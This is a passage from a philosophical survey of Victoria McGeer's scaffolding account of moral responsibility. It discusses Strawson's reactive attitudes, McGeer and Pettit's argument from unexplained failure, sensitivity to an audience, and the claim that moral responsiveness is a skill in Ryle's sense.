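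McGeer goes beyond Strawson in her treatment of the murderer Robert Harris, whom Watson also discusses. Harris had a horrific childhood, and McGeer suspects that his moral capacities were poorly developed. She concludes that he is "exactly the sort of agent we should hold morally responsible", in the hope of developing capacities that may be only nascent in him, though perhaps with some retreat to the objective stance. Strawson, by contrast, includes people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their upbringing among those we tend to set apart, at least to some extent, from ordinary reactive attitudes.

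### Children and patients

Strawson comes closest to saying that the attitudes build the capacity when he remarks that parents' rehearsals gradually turn into true performances, but he is arguing about determinism at the time. He says it would be "grotesque" to think of a child as emerging bit by bit from an area where her behaviour is determined into one where it is not. Growing up is gradual, whereas behaviour is either determined or it isn't, so we cannot be responding to determinism when we begin to treat a child as responsible. This argument holds whether or not the parents' reproaches help the child to develop.

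Strawson's next example is a psychoanalyst, who aims to restore the patient's freedom so that other people no longer need to suspend their ordinary attitudes towards him. Carty emphasizes that Strawson speaks here of a "half-suspension" of those attitudes, because the analyst is neither fully detached nor fully involved. Carty adds that the analyst has to treat the patient as someone who can change his own behaviour with guidance, which fits McGeer's picture fairly well. But the analyst helps him partly by holding back the resentment that his behaviour might provoke in others. So in Strawson's most direct description of how one person can restore another's capacities, resentment is not what restores them. The text is compatible with the scaffolding view, but it also suggests that blame is only one way of helping someone to become responsible, and not always the best.

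### How much depends on Strawson

In 2014 McGeer says that the scaffolding view deserves attention whether or not readers accept her interpretation of Strawson, and she calls her aim "promotional" as well as exegetical. In *Scaffolding Agency*, she sorts Strawson's followers into Conventionalists and Indicativists but says that her purpose is "not primarily exegetical". She credits the worry about desert to Strawson, but it would be just as pressing if he had never mentioned it.

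Manuel Vargas justifies blame in a similar way, but does not attribute the justification to Strawson. According to Holroyd's *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, Vargas thinks that the practice of praise and blame as a whole is justified if it cultivates agents who are sensitive to moral considerations. McGeer "heartily" endorses this. Holroyd, citing Vargas, objects to the argument commonly attributed to Strawson, that we cannot help having the reactive attitudes, because even if that were true, it would only explain why we blame people, not justify it.

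If De Mesel is right about Strawson, McGeer cannot cite him in support of her claim about what justifies the practice. This would not affect her claims that blame helps to develop people's sensitivity to reasons and that a fit target need only be someone whose sensitivity it could help to develop, because those claims are about people, not Strawson's essay. The essay could not have given them much support anyway, since it has no worked-out account of what it is to have a capacity and fail to use it. McGeer needs such an account to explain how the liar can be a fit target even though he ignored the reasons to tell the truth.

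## McGeer and Pettit's argument from unexplained failure

In *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* (2015), McGeer and Pettit ask how someone can have the capacity to respond to a reason, have no excuse, and still fail to respond. They argue that if this capacity is a disposition like fragility, such a person is not to blame, because his failure is bad luck. They offer a different account of the capacity, in which other people's expectations play a part.

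### Generic and specific capacity

A good swimmer has a *generic* capacity to swim, which she keeps while asleep or tied to a chair. She has the *specific* capacity only when nothing stops her from using it, for instance when she is awake and unhurt beside a calm lake. If a child falls into the lake and she does nothing, it matters a great deal which situation she was in.

The man who lied to his friend usually sees that her trust is a reason to be honest, and acts on it. This is his generic capacity, and he would still have had it even if his partners had threatened his family. McGeer and Pettit, unlike Wallace, also require the specific capacity, so on their view the man is to blame for this lie only if nothing stopped him from responding to her trust when he told it.

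When someone with a generic capacity fails to use it, the explanation is often that something got in the way. But whatever got in the way usually also excuses the person. So if we say that nothing got in the liar's way, we rule out not only the excuses but also most of the ordinary explanations of the failure.

### Why the failure looks like bad luck

Applied to the liar, the argument runs roughly as follows:

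1. He is to blame for the lie only if he had the specific capacity to tell the truth and no excuse for failing to use it.
2. On the dispositional analysis, he had this capacity if his psychological make-up would have led him to tell the truth in most situations like the one he was in.
3. So his make-up explains why he would normally tell the truth, but not why he lied this time.
4. Since he had no excuse, no hindrance explains it either.
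5. What remains is chance, or some small causal factor that happened to be present, such as a momentary glitch in his thinking.
6. A glitch is not down to him in any way that would justify blaming him.
7. So he is not to blame, and neither is anyone else who meets the conditions in the first step.

McGeer illustrates the fifth step with a fragile glass that falls and does not break. Nobody caught it, there was no pillow underneath, and gravity was normal. We accept that some chance factor saved the glass and don't look for a deeper explanation. If we explain the lie the same way, it is hard to see what the friend is blaming him for.

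McGeer and Pettit also compare such a person to a champion racehorse that has one slow run. If the horse is healthy, the ground is good, and the trainer can find nothing else wrong, he will probably conclude that it had an off day. He may be disappointed, but it would be odd to resent the horse, and if it could understand him, he might try to cheer it up. Likewise, the friend would have to tell the liar something like "Bad luck, you're usually so honest", because the agent that the dispositional analysis describes seems, in McGeer's words, "more deserving of our consolation than our condemnation".

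The argument does not depend on whether determinism is true. If it is true, earlier events made the glitch inevitable, and if it is false, the lie may have no full explanation. Either way, the failure doesn't seem attributable to the liar. McGeer admits that blame would seem reasonable if the liar had a special causal power to tell the truth and chose not to use it, but she rejects such powers as "spooky". Even such a power might not make blame reasonable, because the friend could ask why he chose not to use it, and if there is no answer, that choice looks like chance too.

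### Laziness and greed

One natural reply is that the explanation could be a fault of the man's own rather than a glitch. Perhaps he was too lazy to think about what he owed his friend.

McGeer thinks this only postpones the problem. If the person lacked the capacity to overcome his laziness in that situation, we are blaming him for something he could do nothing about. If he had it, we need to explain why he failed to use *that* capacity, and since he had no excuse, the answer again seems to be chance. Adding that he was too complacent to fight his laziness does not help, because the same question arises about his complacency.

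The reply is stronger if the explanation is a motive. Suppose the man lied to keep the profits from his double-dealing. Then he lied for a reason, though a bad one, and not because his thinking misfired, whereas the horse had no reason to run slowly. McGeer and Pettit can still ask whether he had the capacity to resist his greed. Suppose he did, and he resists it nine times out of ten. His greed then explains why he lied, but not why he lied this time rather than the other nine, when he was just as greedy. They can attribute that difference to chance.

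Blame may not require an explanation of the difference, though. Suppose a man cheats at cards one evening in ten. He is equally tempted every evening, and nothing special explains why he gives in when he does. The other players will blame him rather than console him, because he cheated to get their money and could have played fairly. Strawson, too, ties resentment to the ill will or indifference that people show, and a person can show indifference in an act even if chance affected whether he performed it.

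So the argument seems weaker for deliberate wrongs than for lapses, such as forgetting a promise or failing to notice that a friend is upset. In a lapse, the person usually has no motive for failing, and the comparison with the horse is close. But even if the reply works for deliberate wrongs, it relies on what the lie shows about the man's attitude to his friend as well as on his capacity to respond to reasons. So McGeer and Pettit can fairly claim that a disposition to respond to reasons does not by itself explain why someone is to blame when it fails.

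### Sensitivity to reasons and sensitivity to audience

McGeer and Pettit's solution is to widen what counts as being responsive to reasons. As Holroyd explains it, someone is directly responsive when he registers a reason and acts on it at the time, and indirectly responsive if he can adjust to reasons he would otherwise miss. McGeer and Pettit think this adjustment depends on *sensitivity to audience*, which means caring how one stands with others whose judgment one accepts as a guide.

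For example, the liar may hardly be thinking about honesty while he works out what to tell his friend. Then he notices how she is looking at him, or imagines what she would say if she found out, and her trust begins to matter to him. He already had reason not to betray her trust, and her presence has made him more sensitive to that reason.

Sensitivity to audience therefore has to work through sensitivity to reasons. If the friend's presence merely made the man want to look good, it would give him an incentive to tell the truth, as an offer of fifty pounds would, but it would not make him any better at responding to the reasons for honesty. In practice, people's motives are probably mixed. Holroyd describes the expectations of an audience as a "situational force" that we may care about both in itself and as a means to something else. But the friend wants the man to be honest because he owes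 it to her, so he can fully meet her expectation only by caring about what he owes her.

Not everyone who is watching counts as an audience of this kind. A security camera may stop the man from stealing, but he doesn't treat it as a guide to what he ought to do. McGeer and Pettit have in mind an *authorized* audience, made up of people whose judgment he does treat as a guide. (He may of course give this authority to people with bad values.)

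McGeer and Pettit compare the two ways of being responsive to the immune system, which defends the body against diseases to which it is already sensitized and can also become sensitized to new ones. Similarly, someone may be insensitive to a particular reason now but able to become sensitive to it when others draw his attention to it. On this view, that ability is part of his responsiveness to reasons.

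The comparison leaves open how long an audience's effect lasts. Doctors distinguish *active* immunity, which the body builds after an infection or vaccination, from *passive* immunity, which comes from antibodies made elsewhere. A newborn's passive immunity, which comes from its mother's antibodies, fades within months. The friend's expectations might likewise make the man more honest for years, or only while she is in the room.

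### When the audience goes

Suppose that Ann and Ben work in a shop, and customers sometimes overpay them by mistake. When a colleague whose judgment they respect is nearby, each of them returns the extra money with probability 0.9 (an invented figure), but they reach that probability in different ways.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Standing sensitivity to reasons | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Extra sensitivity due to the audience | 0.05 | 0.40 |
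| Chance of returning the money when observed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of returning the money when alone | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Expected failures in 100 occasions alone | 15 | 50 |

Ann and Ben have different mixtures of standing sensitivity and audience contribution, but both mixtures add up to 0.9. Their colleague sees only how they behave when she is there, so she can't detect this difference. Once she leaves, Ann fails 1.5 times as often as before, and Ben fails five times as often.

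Adding the numbers is a simplification. Someone with no standing sensitivity to reasons could not reach 0.9 in the way McGeer and Pettit intend, because his audience would have no sensitivity to work through.

Real people seem to differ in how much they rely on an audience. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that autistic people depend less than others on the people around them to validate particular moral judgments, although they generally care about being able to justify their actions to others. It recommends that McGeer's account explicitly allow for the consistent application of moral rules. Someone who relies on such rules may have numbers more like Ann's than Ben's. McGeer and Pettit can presumably accommodate such people, since a high standing sensitivity is enough to make someone responsive. But the less a person needs an audience, the less its presence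 can explain why he is responsible.

Suppose that Ben is alone in the shop and keeps the money. Could he have returned it? If we apply the dispositional test with the shop kept empty, he returns it in only half of the similar situations, just short of "most". Perhaps half is enough, since someone who makes half her free throws can certainly make one. But if we changed his numbers to 0.1 and 0.8, he would still be as reliable as Ann when observed and would nearly always keep the money when alone.

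We could instead include situations in which his colleague is present. Ben then passes the test easily, but those situations differ from his own in the respect his honesty depends on. Similarly, a short-sighted man who has left his glasses at home cannot read a distant road sign, even though he would read it with them on.

But if his glasses were in his pocket, we would say he could have read the sign. An audience can be available in a similar way, because Ben can imagine what his colleague would think. McGeer and Pettit count the audience someone might face as well as the one he does face. If imagining his colleague had half the effect of her being there, his chance of returning the money would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

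This helps only if Ben could have brought her to mind. If he could have and didn't, that failure also needs explaining, and chance is again the obvious candidate. The same difficulty arises for the liar. His friend is standing in front of him but does not know he is lying. Most liars are unobserved in this sense, so they have to imagine an audience that knows the truth.

### "You can tell the truth"

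Even when Ben is observed, he fails one time in ten, and a critic can still call that failure a glitch. So adding a second kind of sensitivity is not enough to solve the problem. The rest of McGeer and Pettit's solution concerns what we are doing when we tell people what they can do.

If the friend sees the man hesitate and says, "You can tell the truth," she appears to be reporting an ability, as she would by saying, "You can speak French." But she is also encouraging him by making clear what she expects and reminding him that she is his audience, which makes him more likely to be honest. McGeer and Pettit call such remarks *evocative* because they help to bring about what they report.

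Suppose the liar has Ben's original numbers, and that someone "can" do something only if he has at least a 0.8 chance of doing it (another invented number). The liar is not yet thinking of his friend as an audience, so his chance of telling the truth is 0.5. If she kept silent, it would be false that he can tell the truth. When she says that he can, she raises his chance to 0.9, which makes her statement true.

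Saying "I promise" is enough to make a promise, but an evocative remark works only if the other person responds to it. The man must already be someone whom his friend's words can help. If he had lost all memory of his business dealings, encouragement would not enable him to tell her about them. Parents rely on the same effect when they tell a nervous child on a bicycle, "You can do it." They may be exaggerating a little, but they would not say it to a baby, who could not ride even with encouragement.

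### "You could have told the truth"

People who say, "You could have told the truth," are usually angry or hurt, and they want the other person to do better. McGeer observes that they rarely say it in "the calm cool tones of a philosopher". So when the man's friend says it after the lie, she seems to be doing more than reporting what he would have done in similar situations, even though encouragement comes too late to make him tell the truth on that occasion.

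McGeer and Pettit explain the remark by connecting it with what the friend could have said beforehand. "You can tell the truth" would have been an *injunction* to be honest as well as a report. When she says afterwards that he could have told the truth, she censures him for ignoring that injunction. Her complaint is that he disregarded a demand he understood, made by someone whose judgment he accepts. The trainer has no such complaint against his horse, which merely ran below its usual standard.

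The friend need not have spoken beforehand. People who live together expect honesty from one another and know that others expect it of them. We can think of this expectation as a standing injunction that applies even when nobody is there to voice it, as a speed limit applies on an empty road. So McGeer and Pettit can say that Ben is open to censure for keeping the money when he was alone, because he ignored a demand he knew his colleagues made of him.

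But a standing injunction can apply to Ben without having much effect on him. He has known all his life that people expect honesty, yet he still has only a 0.5 chance of returning the money when alone. Something else, such as his colleague's presence or a vivid thought of her, would have to raise it to 0.9. If neither was available, a critic may be right that he ignored a demand but wrong that he could have met it. The account is most convincing when someone was there to encourage him, or when he might easily have thought of such a person. It is least convincing for people who depend heavily on an audience and do wrong when they aren't thinking of one.

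If the liar had the capacity to heed the injunction, his failure to do so also seems to need explaining, and chance may again be the only explanation left. McGeer and Pettit's best reply is probably that the friend is making a demand of him, and that she can sensibly do this without knowing why he failed to meet an earlier one. This reply leaves open whether he *deserves* her censure.

In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer requires less of Ben at the moment of the lie. She takes "You could have done otherwise" to mean that he can become sensitive to the reasons he ignored, partly by being blamed for ignoring them. Ben plainly meets this condition, since he responds so well to his colleague. This reading avoids the puzzle about what he could have done in the empty shop, but only by changing what "could have" means. An ordinary person who told Ben he could have done otherwise would probably mean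 that he could have returned the money *then*.

### Which explanations excuse

The original problem was that any explanation of the lie seemed either to excuse the man or to make his failure a matter of chance. If censure is a response to someone who ignored an injunction, the only explanations that excuse the man are those showing that it would have been useless or out of place to urge him to tell the truth.

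This gives a better answer about laziness. If the friend had said, "Think about what you're telling me," the lazy man might well have thought about it. Laziness is the kind of obstacle that urging can help people overcome, so it can explain the lie without excusing it. We don't have to look for a further capacity to overcome laziness and then ask why he failed to use it.

The argument also gives the results we would expect in other cases. If the man did not know that his partners were cheating, no encouragement would have enabled him to tell his friend about it. If his anxiety was uncontrollable, telling him that he could calm down would probably not have helped either. Someone who snaps at a friend after a night shift might have responded to a firm word from her, but it would have been harder for him than usual, and we tend to treat his tiredness as a partial excuse. Someone who cannot respond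 to injunctions at all, such as a newborn baby, is exempt from being held responsible.

The theory also casts doubt on the argument's sixth step, the claim that a glitch is never attributable to the person in a way that would justify blame. Some glitches are sensitive to urging. A pharmacist may misread a label because she lets her mind wander, but pharmacists may well make fewer such slips when others insist that they concentrate. A small seizure would be different, because no insistence could have prevented it. So even if a momentary glitch caused the lie, it need not excuse the man. This seems to be the strongest part of McGeer and Pettit's answer, since it applies to the lapses that raise the hardest version of the problem.

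Threats are a harder case for the theory. If the partners had threatened the man's family, he would have an excuse, even though a persistent friend might still have got the truth out of him. McGeer and Pettit can reply that urging him to tell the truth would have been out of place, because the threat gave him a strong reason to keep quiet. That seems right, but it means we cannot identify excuses just by asking whether urging would have worked. We also have to judge what it was reasonable to ask of him, much as Brink and Nelkin do when they ask whether someone had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing.

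### When nobody has made the demand

Sometimes nobody around a person objects to the wrong he does. Holroyd, who defends a version of McGeer and Pettit's view, points out that they do not fully specify who belongs to a person's prospective audience. It may include only people he can realistically expect to face, or anyone in the moral community whom he could conceive of facing, even if he is unlikely ever to meet them.

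The difference matters for her example of Bert, a philosopher in the second half of the twentieth century who always writes "he" when he means people in general. Almost everyone around him does the same, and only a few marginalized feminist thinkers object. He has never thought of his choice of pronoun as a moral issue. None of the readers he expects will make him more sensitive to the reasons against writing this way, but if his audience also includes the feminist critics, he may well be able to respond to those reasons with their help.

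Manuel Vargas takes a different view of such cases, which Holroyd calls *circumstantialism*. He thinks a person's circumstances partly determine whether he is a responsible agent. If they make him insensitive to a moral consideration, he may not be a responsible agent in that context, and so he does not need an excuse. Vargas applies this to implicit bias, the unconscious associations that can affect how people judge others. In another of Holroyd's examples, Alfred draws up an all-white, all-male shortlist for a job, unaware that such associations have influenced his reading of the applications. Vargas holds that people are not yet responsible for such actions, because too few know about implicit bias or how to reduce it.

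Holroyd objects that we are nearly always insensitive to some moral consideration, so on Vargas's view we may hardly ever be responsible agents without qualification. Vargas could avoid this by requiring less sensitivity, but she thinks his view would then no longer be circumstantialist. She prefers McGeer and Pettit's account because it allows other people to expand someone's capacities, whereas Vargas emphasizes how circumstances can limit them.

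But if we take the broader reading of "audience", on which Bert's audience includes anyone from whom he could conceivably have learned, then he could have learned to avoid nearly all moral mistakes, and ignorance will hardly ever be an excuse.

McGeer and Pettit's account of censure suggests a solution. Bert is fit to be held responsible, because he could become sensitive to the reasons against writing as he does. But nobody whose judgment he accepts has asked him to write differently, so he has ignored no injunction and is not to blame. Holroyd reaches a similar conclusion by rejecting the assumption that a responsible agent must be liable to praise or blame. She suggests that other responses, such as disappointment, may suit cases like Bert's better. If a colleague Bert respects later explains the problem to him and he carries on out of laziness, he will no longer have an excuse, and the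 colleague can tell him that he could have written "she".

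## Moral responsiveness as a skill that others help sustain

In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer traces the puzzle about unexplained failure to the assumption that the capacity to respond to reasons works like fragility. A glass is fragile at a given moment because of its structure at that moment, regardless of its history or who is around it. She thinks responding to moral reasons is more like speaking a language. People get better at it by doing it and seeing how others respond, and they get worse if they stop. If she is right, we can't tell what the liar is capable of just by examining his state of mind when he lied.

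### Habits and skills

She takes the contrast between habits and skills from Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that we can understand human intelligence in terms of dispositions to act and think in various ways. Reciting the alphabet and tying one's shoelaces are habits. Driving a car, climbing mountains and constructing arguments are skills, which Ryle also called intelligent capacities. A habit produces much the same performance every time, but with a skill "one performance is modified by its predecessors" and the agent "is still learning".

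Ryle also thought that people acquire habits through drill and skills through training. Kasirzadeh and McGeer explain in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* that drill consists of repetition, whereas training uses criticism and example to develop the learner's own judgment. A mother who makes her son say "sorry" whenever he bumps into someone is drilling him. If she asks him why his sister is crying and what he could do about it, she is training him.

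A man who is honest from mere habit would answer every question truthfully, even when a violent husband asks where his wife is staying. Someone skilled at responding to reasons would see that this question is different. McGeer adds responding to reasons to Ryle's list of skills, and examples like this make that plausible. Ryle came close to adding it himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* quote a passage in which he compares thinking to fencing and skating, and calls it "a consortium of competences and skills" that people can exercise well or badly.

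### What marks a skill

People have skills in different degrees, and the same person can improve. McGeer concedes that the same is true of dispositions. One glass can be more fragile than another, and heat treatment can make a glass less fragile. A defender of the dispositional analysis can say that someone who has become more responsive to reasons now responds to them in a wider range of circumstances.

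McGeer relies more on practice. Her *Mind-making practices* (2015) uses chess as an example. You can learn the rules of chess from a book and still play badly, because learning to apply them takes many games and a lot of correction from other players. Similarly, the liar has presumably known since childhood that it is wrong to lie to friends, but he may lack the know-how to notice, during an awkward conversation about his business, that his friend is relying on him to tell her the truth.

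Skills also take practice to keep. Someone who spoke a foreign language well as a child may no longer understand it as an adult, whereas a glass stays fragile however long it goes unused. McGeer thinks we overlook how much upkeep our skills need because we practise many of them constantly. She admits that this also makes it hard to measure how quickly they would decay without practice. Few adults go without human company long enough for anyone to observe the effect on their moral sensitivity, and those who do, such as prisoners in solitary confinement, suffer in so many other ways that the results would be hard to interpret.

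The feedback a person needs depends on the skill. A target shooter would benefit from a teacher, but she can see for herself where her shots went. Someone learning a language has to rely on other speakers' reactions, because his success depends on whether they understand him.

### Why the feedback has to come from other people

McGeer thinks moral skill resembles language in this respect. Moral reasons are mostly about how people ought to treat and regard one another. People work this out together by developing shared norms, which they keep revising as their knowledge and circumstances change. Anyone who wants to follow or challenge these norms has to keep up with how others understand them.

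Even a simple norm such as "don't lie to your friends" leaves a lot open to interpretation. Suppose the man had told his friend nothing false but had changed the subject whenever she mentioned his work. Whether he deceived her depends partly on what they expect of each other, and he will probably learn this from how she reacts. Norms also change, so someone like Bert, the philosopher who always wrote "he" for people in general, can follow the norms he grew up with perfectly and still fail to meet current ones.

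Segundo-Ortin and Kalis, in *Agency in Behavior Settings*, use McGeer's work to explain how social settings shape what people do, and they give an example from childhood. A child says he wants a sandwich, and his parent tells him that she then expects him to eat it. The child is learning what it is to want something in a way that others can rely on. In their summary, people share such norms publicly and negotiate them whenever they call one another to account.

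This argument shows that people need feedback from others, but not yet that the feedback must include resentment. A language teacher can correct a pupil's grammar without feeling hurt, and the friend could in principle explain calmly how she had understood their friendship. The argument also fits some moral reasons better than others. People can see that it is wrong to set fire to a cat without negotiating the matter again. McGeer allows that moral reasons may extend beyond relationships between people, so her claim seems safest for the large part of morality in which shared understandings matter.

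Some evidence also suggests that people can go a long time between corrections. From 1947, the psychologists Roger Barker and Herbert Wright recorded the daily behaviour of children in Oskaloosa, Kansas. As Segundo-Ortin and Kalis recount, the psychologists expected to explain each child's behaviour by what other people had just said or done to him, but they found no social cues that predicted it reliably. The child's location was a better predictor. Different children behaved more alike in the same place, such as a drugstore or an arithmetic class, than one child did in different places. This suggests that feedback may not have to be very frequent to sustain moral responsiveness. It does not refute McGeer's view, because people in such places sometimes correct one another and often correct themselves, presumably having learned from earlier corrections.

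### When the liar is sorry

McGeer gives resentment a special role because it belongs to the kind of exchange she described in earlier work, including *Co-reactive attitudes and the making of moral community* (2012). In *Scaffolding Agency*, she follows two such exchanges from start to finish.

In the case of the lie, the first begins when the friend finds out and resents what the man did. She wants him to explain himself. He has no excuse, so he can only admit that her trust was a reason to tell the truth and that he failed to respond to it. McGeer thinks a blamer demands more than this admission, so the friend also wants him to regret the lie and take responsibility for doing better. When he shows remorse, she can see that he has understood her complaint, and she forgives him. By forgiving him, she expresses confidence that he will do better, which makes him more confident too. The next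 time someone who trusts him asks an awkward question, he is more likely to notice what he owes them.

Following Bernard Williams, McGeer calls attitudes of this kind *proleptic*, meaning that they treat someone as already having a quality and so help bring it about. She admits this can sound paradoxical but thinks the paradox disappears once we see the capacity as a skill. For example, parents talk to toddlers in full sentences before the toddlers can follow them, and this is partly how toddlers learn to follow.

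The account also explains why remorse and forgiveness belong with resentment. McGeer points out that the account fits Strawson's long list of reactive attitudes better than it fits Wallace's short one, which leaves out forgiveness.

A sceptic could say that perhaps the man was sorry so quickly because he knew all along that he should have told the truth. If so, his friend's resentment revealed a capacity without enlarging it. One conversation cannot settle this, because we would have to know whether he handles later occasions better than he would have if she had said nothing.

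### When the liar is indignant

Suppose instead that the friend had asked about a colleague's illness. The man had promised to keep it secret, and he lied because refusing to answer would have given it away. When she blames him, he is indignant because he thinks he did nothing wrong and she has no right to demand an apology.

On McGeer's account, he is now demanding in turn that she change her mind about him. They disagree about which reasons should have guided him, so at least one of them has something to learn. She may come to see that friendship does not entitle her to other people's secrets, and he may see that he could have warned her long ago that there were things he couldn't discuss. Ideally they agree on who missed which reasons and why, and both probably become more responsive.

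Without exchanges like this one, blame would be little more than a way of making people conform to whoever blames them. McGeer describes something similar in chess. When a move seems to make no sense, the players conclude that one of them is mistaken, and they have to work out which.

But chess players can look up the rules, whereas the two friends can't and may agree on the wrong answer. An employee whose boss blames him for going home on time might apologize sincerely and resolve to stay late. To both of them, this would feel just like McGeer's ideal exchange, but she would not count it as progress, because she wants people to become better at tracking "the reasons that there are". They may need someone else, such as the employee's family, to object to what they have agreed.

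### What someone needs in order to be a fit target

According to McGeer, a person needs only a "susceptibility to the scaffolding power of reactive attitudes" to be a fit target of blame, provided he experiences these attitudes as moral address.

*Susceptibility* requires that the man's psychology allow his friend's blame to make him more sensitive to reasons. Her blame may still fail to do so on this occasion, perhaps because he is too proud to listen. He may also have been unable to respond to her trust when he lied, as long as he could become sensitive to reasons of that kind with her help.

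The *scaffolding power* of blame is its power to develop and sustain people's responsiveness to reasons. If a man stops lying to a friend only because he hates being shouted at, the friend has deterred him without making him more responsive to reasons. The metaphor is slightly misleading, since builders take scaffolding down once a building can stand by itself. McGeer thinks that even when people can largely manage on their own, they still depend on others to help them maintain their standards and push them to improve.

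A morally responsive person must also experience the reactive attitudes *as moral address*. A dog scolded by its owner may slink away and stay off the sofa in future, but it presumably finds the scolding unpleasant without taking it as a complaint about what it ought to have done. McGeer says that an account of susceptibility must explain both how people recognize that reactive attitudes express demands and why they respond to those demands. An anthropologist from another planet might understand why people resent one another, and so recognize the demand their resentment expresses, but not respond to it because he doesn't care if they resent him.

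McGeer describes her requirement as more modest than the Indicative View's. Invented figures can show how the two differ. Carl grew up among swindlers and has a 0.2 probability of telling the truth to people who trust him. Each serious exchange of the kind described above closes a quarter of the gap between his present probability and certainty, so he reaches 0.4 after one exchange, 0.55 after two and about 0.81 after five. Dora has a 0.9 probability of telling the truth, but she relies on fixed principles, and nothing anyone says to her changes that figure. Dora passes the dispositional test but fails McGeer's requirement, while Carl does the reverse.

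Carl's case shows why the requirement seems modest. But when Dora does lie, most people would probably think it fitting to resent her, so in her case McGeer asks for more than the Indicative View does. McGeer could reply that there are no people like Dora, because a moral capacity that feedback could not affect would soon decay or fall behind changing norms. That may be true, but it depends on how quickly the skill decays, which is hard to test.

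Susceptibility also comes in degrees. If each exchange closed only a hundredth of the gap, Carl would need 47 exchanges to reach an even chance of telling the truth. McGeer does not say how much susceptibility is enough, though she would exempt people only on good evidence of a psychological disorder.

### The part played by emotion

McGeer leaves the psychology of susceptibility mostly open. She speculates that ordinary human emotional sensitivities will turn out to be very important, but she doesn't say in this paper what they do.

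Her requirement leaves out the wrongdoer's feelings, yet in her first exchange the friend wants the man to feel sorry. He could listen to the friend, agree with everything she says, calmly promise to be honest in future, and keep his word for the rest of his life. He would seem to have become more responsive to reasons, but she might still resent him because he doesn't seem to mind having hurt her.

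Kasirzadeh and McGeer tentatively suggest that we want wrongdoers to suffer because we think they don't care enough about other people, and we hope to correct this by making them feel the wrong they did. Guilt would then matter because it motivates people, and an agent with another source of motivation could do without it. They raise this possibility for artificial systems but leave open whether anything could replace human emotion in this role.

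On this explanation, the calm man's lack of guilt would not matter as long as something else motivated him to behave better. His friend may disagree. If she wants him to care about her, guilt is part of what she is demanding, so better behaviour alone would not be enough.

### In what sense McGeer is a constructivist

McGeer calls her view "constructivist" and says that it is neither anti-realist nor straightforwardly realist. She means that people build the capacity for moral responsiveness over time and with one another's help, as a student builds up her French with help from her teachers. The capacity is real, just as the student's French is. McGeer does not mean that a community makes people responsible by deciding that they are, as the editors of *Vogue* can make white knee-socks fashionable.

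McGeer admits that the label is a bit misleading, because she accepts that skills depend on objective features of the people who have them. She allows that the Scaffolding View could count as a variant of the Indicative View. The two views seem to give the same verdict on the rats of Autun, since blaming the rats would not have made them more sensitive to the reasons against eating other people's grain. She agrees with the Conventionalist that people can renegotiate the norms about who counts as responsible, but she thinks those norms track, however imperfectly, a feature that agents have or lack regardless of the norms.

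McGeer therefore seems to be a constructivist about responsiveness to reasons and a realist about what makes someone a fit target for blame. The man's friends have helped make him as responsive as he is, but they could not have done so unless he was already susceptible to their influence. Like the Indicativists, she thinks that blame presupposes something already in place, but she disagrees with them about what it is.

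### Whether skills are just complicated dispositions

Vihvelin, one of the new dispositionalists, holds that our capacities to choose for reasons differ "in complexity but not in kind" from dispositions like fragility. She could accept that people acquire these capacities through practice and still deny that this makes the capacities different in kind.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer consider the objection that an exact physical copy of a fluent French speaker would speak French at once, without ever having practised. They agree that it would, but reply that human abilities fade with disuse, presumably because the brain networks behind them need regular activation. The copy would therefore have to practise to keep its French.

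The need for upkeep doesn't distinguish skills from other dispositions very well, though. A car battery has no skills, but it gradually loses its power to start the engine if nobody drives the car, and driving restores that power. Kasirzadeh and McGeer also note that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, keep their abilities fairly well without practice. Decay through disuse therefore seems to be a feature of human brains rather than of skill as such.

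Ryle's original point about learning works better, because a battery does not learn from failing to start a car. Kasirzadeh and McGeer develop this point by considering how *robust* a disposition is, meaning how wide a range of conditions it appears in. A dog that sits only when its master tells it to has a less robust disposition than one that sits for anybody. A skilled driver can cope with a huge range of roads and conditions, and Kasirzadeh and McGeer find it incredible that her brain could already contain the right response to each of them. They conclude that she copes because she keeps adjusting, so the robustness of her skill is "spread out over time". We would miss that robustness if we considered only how she would respond in various situations as she is now.

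A dispositionalist can answer that the driver must then already be disposed to adjust. This seems right, and McGeer can accept it. In *Intelligent Capacities* (2018), she defends a view of the "distinctive dispositional nature" of skills, which implies that skills are dispositions of some sort.

Philosophers also disagree about how sharply skills differ from habits. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think the difference is probably one of degree. Huffermann, in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, uses research on how people control their movements to argue that habits are a form of intelligent behaviour, though he agrees with Ryle that habits and skills lie on a continuum. Pavese (2026), in *Skill*, separates skills more firmly from habits, talents and virtues, and suggests that skill is a natural kind, a category we find in the world rather than impose on it.

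Pavese's view would help McGeer only if moral responsiveness is a skill and not a virtue, which is open to doubt. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose to make a child laugh shows no lack of skill, but a man who lies on purpose for profit does seem to show a lack of moral responsiveness. McGeer can answer that moral skill includes acting on reasons as well as recognizing them, so the liar has failed to exercise it well. But then being good at moral skill includes caring about the reasons, and feedback that improves someone's technique may not make him care more.

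Calling the capacity a skill also doesn't explain why the man lied, since even a good pianist may play a wrong note by chance. On McGeer's theory, the friend can still fittingly blame him if he can learn from what she says. But this follows from the susceptibility requirement, whether the ability to learn from blame is a skill or an ordinary disposition.

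## Whether people deserve blame for a capacity still being built

If being able to learn from blame is enough to make someone a fit target of it, people can be fit targets before they have learned much. Carl grew up among swindlers and rarely told the truth until the people he had deceived criticized him for it, but McGeer would count him as a fit target from the start. The exchanges that made him more honest all came after his first lie, and it is hard to see how they could make it fair to blame him for that lie.

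### Learning French and speaking French

A defender of the more usual view can say that McGeer credits Carl only with the ability to develop a capacity he doesn't yet have. Suppose an English tourist in Lyon meets a lost child who speaks only French, and she can't tell him the way to the police station. She could learn French in a year or two, but nobody would say that she could have given him directions that afternoon, and nobody would blame her for failing to. Aristotle drew much the same distinction between someone who can learn grammar and someone who knows it but isn't using it.

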